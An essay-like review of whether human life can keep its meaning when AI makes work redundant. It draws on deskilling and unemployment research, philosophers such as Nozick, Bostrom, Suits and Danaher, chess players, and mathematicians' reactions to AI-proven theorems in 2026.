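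Ordinary jobs already show early signs of this. In data from 2013, the jobs easiest to automate tended to be those that people found less satisfying and less meaningful. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* finds that this pattern had disappeared by 2023, because language models could also do parts of jobs that people find rewarding, such as teaching and therapy. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) reports that the tasks most exposed to AI are disproportionately those that workers associate with creativity, happiness and freedom. It describes "mass demoralization" as a more central risk than mass unemployment.

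In *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, Scripter (2026) argues that the usual reply, that people can find meaning elsewhere, overlooks how deeply meaning is embedded in particular lives. For example, a translator of 55 may have chosen her city because of her work and met her spouse and most of her friends through it. Pottery is also meaningful, but telling her so would not help her much. The objection is strong for the first generation to lose its work but weaker for their grandchildren, who would build their lives around something else from the start.

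### Dependence on obedient machines

According to another argument, which circulated in 2025 and 2026, machines would be dangerous because they obey. A machine offers to do something for you, and accepting saves effort. You practise less and get worse at it, so the machine's help is more valuable next time, and you accept more of it. Each choice is reasonable, but together they leave people comfortable, able to do very little and with nothing they need to do. People give up their tools willingly, whereas Williamson's humanoids had to take them away. Better alignment speeds this up, because it makes machines better at giving people what they ask for.

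Some evidence supports the first half of the argument. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths that can become cancer. Before the system was introduced, the doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients. A few months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it. The study compared 1,443 patients examined before or after the change but didn't assign them at random, so something else may have caused part of the drop.

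*Consequences of cognitive offloading* (Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff, 2021) suggests that the loss isn't inevitable. In its experiments, each with 172 participants, people copied patterns on a screen and could look back at the original. Those who looked back more did the task better but remembered less of it afterwards. However, people who were made to look back as much as possible remembered the patterns almost as well as those who looked back less, if they knew that a memory test was coming and so wanted to learn them.

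An obedient machine would help people learn if they asked it to. Professional Go players improved after AlphaGo because they used programs as teachers. But what people ask for at a given moment may not be what they want overall, as when they pay for a gym membership and don't use it. They could tell the machine to refuse to help them on certain days, but a corrigible machine has to let its owner cancel that instruction, so the rule would last only as long as the owner kept to it.

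Some people who make this argument want designers to build systems that can't work without human judgment. People aren't redundant if a system needs their judgment. But if designers could have left it out, requiring it leaves somebody worse off, like the 20 patients in the surgeon's case. People might accept this for writing advertisements, but they are unlikely to accept it for surgery.

People can lose an ability without losing their purpose. Most people can't light a fire without matches, and their lives are no less meaningful for it. Losing abilities would make life pointless only if people found nothing else worth doing.

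### Feeling that life has meaning

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick described the best-known test of whether feelings are enough. He imagined scientists stimulating your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank. Nozick expected most people to refuse to spend their lives in this "experience machine". He thought they want to do certain things, not just experience doing them, and to be a certain kind of person, which someone floating in a tank isn't.

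Felipe De Brigard reversed the question in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) by asking students to imagine that they were already in a machine like Nozick's and could leave. Of those told nothing about their real lives, 46% chose to stay. The figure was 87% among those told they were really in a maximum-security prison, and 50% among those told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. People may therefore refuse to enter Nozick's machine partly because they are attached to the life they know. But about half of those told nothing about their real lives chose to give up a pleasant life for an unknown real one, which is hard to explain if people care only about how life feels.

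In a post-instrumental world, people could feel that their lives were meaningful whenever they liked. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* points out that people often describe a drug trip or a mystical vision as the most meaningful experience of their lives, and an advanced civilisation could produce such states. The remaining worry is that the feeling would be mistaken. A doctor who cures thousands of people but feels that life is pointless may be making the opposite mistake, and might only need a pill to change that feeling.

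Philosophers disagree about what a meaningful life requires, apart from the feeling of meaning. Thaddeus Metz thinks it requires an orientation towards the good that actually produces value in the world. As Hammerton explains, Bostrom accepts that life in his utopia would not meet this requirement, because nobody's efforts would produce anything that wouldn't exist anyway. But people could still love and appreciate what is good, and would have more opportunity to do so than they have now. Bostrom asks why that shouldn't be enough, and develops a theory of meaning on which it can be.

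Hammerton replies that Bostrom shows only that one plausible theory allows for meaning in utopia, and doesn't systematically defend that theory against its rivals. This matters because Metz's requirement has considerable intuitive support. A life spent admiring doctors seems less meaningful than a life spent being one. But few people think that a nun who spends her life in prayer, or a person too ill to help anyone, has a meaningless life. Usefulness is probably one source of meaning, not a requirement for it.

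### What could survive deep redundancy

Bostrom lists several sources of value that don't depend on being useful, which The Independent calls "five rings of defence" against futility:

- Pleasure. Bostrom thinks people dismiss this too quickly because they picture drug addicts. A life of great joy might turn out to be worth a lot to those who had tried it.
- Rich experience. People could take pleasure in beauty, truth or goodness, with minds better able to appreciate them.
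- Activity for its own sake. Some things may be worth doing even if they produce nothing.
- Artificial purpose. Golfers want to get a ball into 18 holes using only golf clubs. The goal is arbitrary, but having it gives them something to do. Because the rules are part of the goal, a machine that dropped the ball into each hole would be no help.
- Social and cultural ties. Other people can want you, and nobody else, to do something.

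Bostrom illustrates the last of these with two people. If Anna cares about satisfying Ben's wishes, and Ben wishes that Anna would do something herself, then Anna has a real purpose that she can't pass to a machine. Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking, gives the example of someone who asks a friend to speak at their wedding and is disappointed when the friend gets an AI to write the speech, even if it is a good one. Similarly, robots couldn't keep a community's traditions alive by performing its rituals. Bostrom also thinks there may be "quiet values", such as honouring ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape, that people overlook now because more urgent needs take up their attention.

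Astral Codex Ten calls purposes of this kind a little gimmicky. One person could promise to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climber prevents sadness and the first person helps by providing a purpose. That looks circular, but the couple would have wanted a speech even if their friend had plenty to do, and most of what people want from their friends and families is like this. The circular cases would be a problem only if they were all that was left.

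The review also argues that superintelligence would probably change religion. If people found out which religion was true, worship might come to feel like an administrative chore. The review prefers an idea that Bostrom mentions almost in passing, of zones where the machines don't operate and a climber who fell would really die. The rules would be difficult to write, because someone would have to decide in advance whether the machines should rescue a dying climber who shouted that it had all been a mistake.

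Politics is another possible source of purpose, which the review says Bostrom barely discusses. It should last longest where people are in control. A controlled superintelligence can work out how to carry out people's decisions, but if it also made the decisions, it would no longer be under their control. So people would have at least one job they couldn't hand over. But it wouldn't give most of them much to do, since one vote among eight billion hardly ever changes the result. Local decisions would help more, because one vote is much more likely to decide the result in a town of 500.

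Hammerton's more general complaint is that Bostrom never says how to weigh these goods against each other. Bostrom suggests that immense pleasure and beauty might make up for a shortage of meaning, but he doesn't explain how much each contributes to a life, so we can't tell whether they would. Hammerton also thinks many readers will doubt that deep redundancy deserves so much attention now. Bostrom argues early on that people may soon face consequential choices about the future, and that extreme cases reveal what we value, but he never returns to these points. The first criticism is more damaging, because without a way to compare the goods, an optimist and a pessimist could agree about everything that would happen in utopia and still disagree about whether to build it.

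### Games and a life without work

The philosopher Bernard Suits thought that people in a perfect world would do nothing but play games. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A runner could cut across the field to reach the finishing line, but accepts a rule against it in order to have a race. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls a race run for this reason a "striving game". According to *What remains for us?*, Nguyen says that players of such games reverse means and ends, choosing the goal for the sake of the struggle.

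In Suits's utopia, people can get anything they want from machines by thought alone. One inhabitant, John Striver, gets bored and decides to build a house by hand. Another, William Seeker, wants to make scientific discoveries, although he could look up all the answers on the computers. Both accept unnecessary obstacles, so by Suits's definition carpentry and science have become games. The utopia is richer than it sounds, since any activity that people do for a living today could continue as a game.

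But the book ends with a vision in which someone convinces the people of utopia that they are only playing games, and they decide that their lives aren't worth living. Suits saw that many people need to believe they are doing something useful, which is much the same as Conti's objection.

John Danaher, a philosopher of law and technology, defends a version of Suits's utopia in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He first argues that work is bad for most people because employers have great power over them, their jobs are often insecure, the rewards are unfairly distributed, and work takes over much of their free time. So he thinks we should welcome automation at work. He is much less happy about automation outside work, because it cuts the link between what people do and what happens in the world.

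Danaher considers two responses. People could upgrade themselves with technology to keep up with machines, or they could leave practical problems to the machines and devote themselves to games, broadly understood. He prefers the second, partly because upgrading could keep everyone competing as they do now. Games can still demand skill, courage and fairness. People can make real friends while playing them, and a chess player who wins has really beaten someone, so a life of games isn't life in an experience machine.

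Games may be a less reliable source of meaning than Suits and Danaher hope. An Astral Codex Ten post describes weightlifting after scientists have understood genes and training completely. A computer could predict without error what every athlete would lift after a year. The gold medal would go to whoever had the best genes and missed the fewest sessions. If athletes had artificial bodies, the result would depend on who had the best body and how the rules defined an unfair advantage. However, this predictability affects sports that measure one physical quantity much more than games in which players react to each other. Many amateurs also enjoy running races they know they will lose.

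Danaher's case is strongest for people with bad jobs and weakest for Conti's surgeon. A warehouse worker who takes up competitive cycling has probably gained, while a surgeon who does the same has given up saving lives. The patients certainly benefit from better care, but a game can't replace the good that the surgeon did, so Danaher has to argue that the patients' gain and the surgeon's freedom outweigh this loss.

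### People who already live without work

In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied unemployment in Marienthal, an Austrian village whose only large employer, a textile factory, had closed. The villagers had far more time to read, and the library had stopped charging them, but between 1929 and 1931 the number of books they borrowed fell by half. They were also very poor, so the study can't show what free time would do to people with enough money.

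Later research has larger samples. Paul and Moser (2009), in *Unemployment impairs mental health*, combined 237 studies that compared people at one time and 87 that followed them over time. They found psychological problems in 34% of the unemployed and 16% of people with jobs. On average, the unemployed scored about half a standard deviation worse on mental health, a medium-sized difference.

Chan, Bales and colleagues (2026), in *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, review this research with AI in mind. In Denmark, which has a generous welfare state, people who lost their jobs in plant closures had a 79% higher risk of death that year and still had an 11% higher risk twenty years later. Unemployed people are much less satisfied with their lives than people with jobs, although some research finds that their day-to-day mood is about the same. This difference resembles the one between feeling good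 and having something to live for.

Jahoda later argued that work gives people more than money, such as a structure for the day, status and a shared purpose. An Australian study that Chan and colleagues cite partly supports this. Financial strain was the best predictor of unemployed people's wellbeing, but the loss of those three things also mattered. A basic income would solve the financial problem but would not replace the structure, status and shared purpose that people lose with their jobs.

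Lottery winners seem to value these benefits, because 85% to 89% of them kept working in the American and Swedish studies. The average prize was nearly $400,000 in Sweden and $7.2 million in one of the American studies. Their choice to keep working shows that people want more from work than pay. But it is weak evidence of whether they would want work that helped nobody, because a nurse who wins the lottery still has patients who need her.

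People seem to fare much better in retirement than in unemployment. In one study, about 70% of retired people reported little change in wellbeing, 25% got worse and then recovered, and 5% improved. No group declined permanently, although the sample left out people who died within about eight years. It matters a great deal whether people chose to retire. Between 20% and 30% of retired people feel that illness, redundancy or family duties forced them to stop working, and their wellbeing falls much as it does among the unemployed.

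When unemployed people in a German study reached retirement age, their life satisfaction rose significantly, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. A wider European study found that depression fell by 23% when people passed the early retirement age. They were no more useful afterwards than before, so much of the harm must have come from being expected to work. Unemployment also hurts less where many other people are unemployed. In a post-instrumental world nobody would be expected to work, so the shame of unemployment might largely disappear.

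The comparison with retirement has limits. People often see retirement as a reward for decades of work, and someone who had never been useful couldn't see it that way. Retirement also seems to weaken memory and thinking, and on average it slightly reduces people's sense of purpose, though people leaving physically demanding jobs with little freedom often gain a stronger one. Volunteering helps with both, even at one or two hours a week. But it helps more when people feel appreciated, and food banks, which appreciate their volunteers because they need them, wouldn't exist in a world of deep redundancy.

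Jobs that exist partly to keep people employed may be closer to invented purpose. Before oil prices fell in 2014, the Gulf states guaranteed many citizens undemanding public jobs. Public employees in Arab countries report being happier than private-sector employees. But public jobs also offered better pay and more security, so these reports don't show that people are happy to do work that doesn't matter.

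### Chess players

People kept playing chess after Deep Blue's victory in 1997, and they still play it now that a program on a phone can beat any human. Chess.com announced in December 2022 that it had 100 million members, although many accounts are inactive. Tournaments ban computer help, and cheating causes scandals. Spectators evidently care about both the quality of the moves and who found them, as Suits and Danaher would predict.

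Not everyone adapts to being outperformed by machines. The Go champion Lee Sedol retired three years after losing to AlphaGo, apparently because being the best human wasn't enough for him. He explained that even the best human player now faced "an entity that cannot be defeated".

The popularity of chess shows that people go on enjoying a game after machines surpass them. But chess never had a practical purpose for computers to take away, and its players can still be useful in the rest of their lives. Its popularity therefore doesn't show that people could turn useful work into a game and enjoy it as much.

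### Mathematicians in 2026

Proving theorems was a job that people regarded as among the highest human achievements. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated manuscripts across many fields of mathematics. According to Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the mathematician Hugo Duminil-Copin said the release had "annihilated" his field of research. Many younger researchers wondered whether a career in mathematics still made sense.

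AI then helped prove more famous results. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI both released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. This settled whether certain quantities are too hard to compute efficiently, a question theoretical computer scientists had worked on since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson discusses both proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026).

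Not all reactions were gloomy. People who want to know the answer to a problem can be glad when anyone finds it. In *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, written before the November proofs, Aaronson discusses a run of AI results in theoretical computer science, including one on a problem that a friend had worked on as a student. He says the result "that excites me most personally" is a different one, about how hard it is to compute the quantity that appears in VP ≠ VNP.

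Sergiu Klainerman, a mathematician at Princeton, thinks the despair comes from a mistake about what mathematics is for. For him, the aim is to understand why things are true, and proofs are a way of checking discoveries. In the 1820s Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula of a certain kind solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained why, by studying the symmetries of the solutions. Mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's proof, but Galois's ideas transformed algebra. Klainerman would welcome machines that did the technical work. The complete proof in his own research, on the stability of black holes, runs to well over two thousand pages, and he can think of no more important goal than a shorter proof that shows why the result is true.

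This reply makes two claims. The first is that people will go on inventing the important concepts because machines can't. Klainerman was writing before the November proofs, and Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, expects AI to become superhuman at mathematics within a few years, including at proposing conjectures and insightful definitions. If Tsimerman is right, the first claim will soon be false. The second claim, that understanding is valuable, doesn't depend on who understands something first. Even if a machine understands a theorem before you do, you still have to understand it yourself, at least until machines can edit your brain.

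There is plenty to understand. The first version of the Riemann proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Reading a line every two seconds for eight hours a day, a person would need more than three years to finish it. A version of 76,000 lines, which Michael Rubinstein discusses in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), appeared within a week and would take just over five days to read at the same pace. Reading it wouldn't be enough to understand it, and people could spend many years working out its ideas. They would be like Suits's William Seeker, except that they could look up an explanation only if the machine had written one.

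Institutions have begun to reward understanding more directly. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for 2027 because AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers, which are public and carry the authors' names, and each paper needs a video of an author explaining it, according to the programme committee's *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026). Authors and reviewers may both use AI. In November the public list showed 1,665 submissions, up from about 800 for earlier editions. Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026) reports that a group of professors has also urged hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, together with any earlier ones, and to test how well candidates understand them.

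Chess rules forbid computers so that the moves remain human, whereas STOC lets people use machines to find results and asks them to show that they understand those results. But the committee was trying to manage a large increase in submissions, not to give people's lives meaning, and submissions may have risen more because of competition for jobs than because of enthusiasm.

Mathematicians' distress is also hard to interpret. They fear for their careers and complain about how OpenAI released its results, so some of their unhappiness would go away if they had secure salaries and better treatment. All of this happened within a few months, and nobody has measured their feelings as carefully as researchers have measured those of the unemployed. Mathematicians can also still move to other useful work, which would not exist in a post-instrumental world. One recent Fields medallist has left mathematics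 to work on AI safety, according to Compact.
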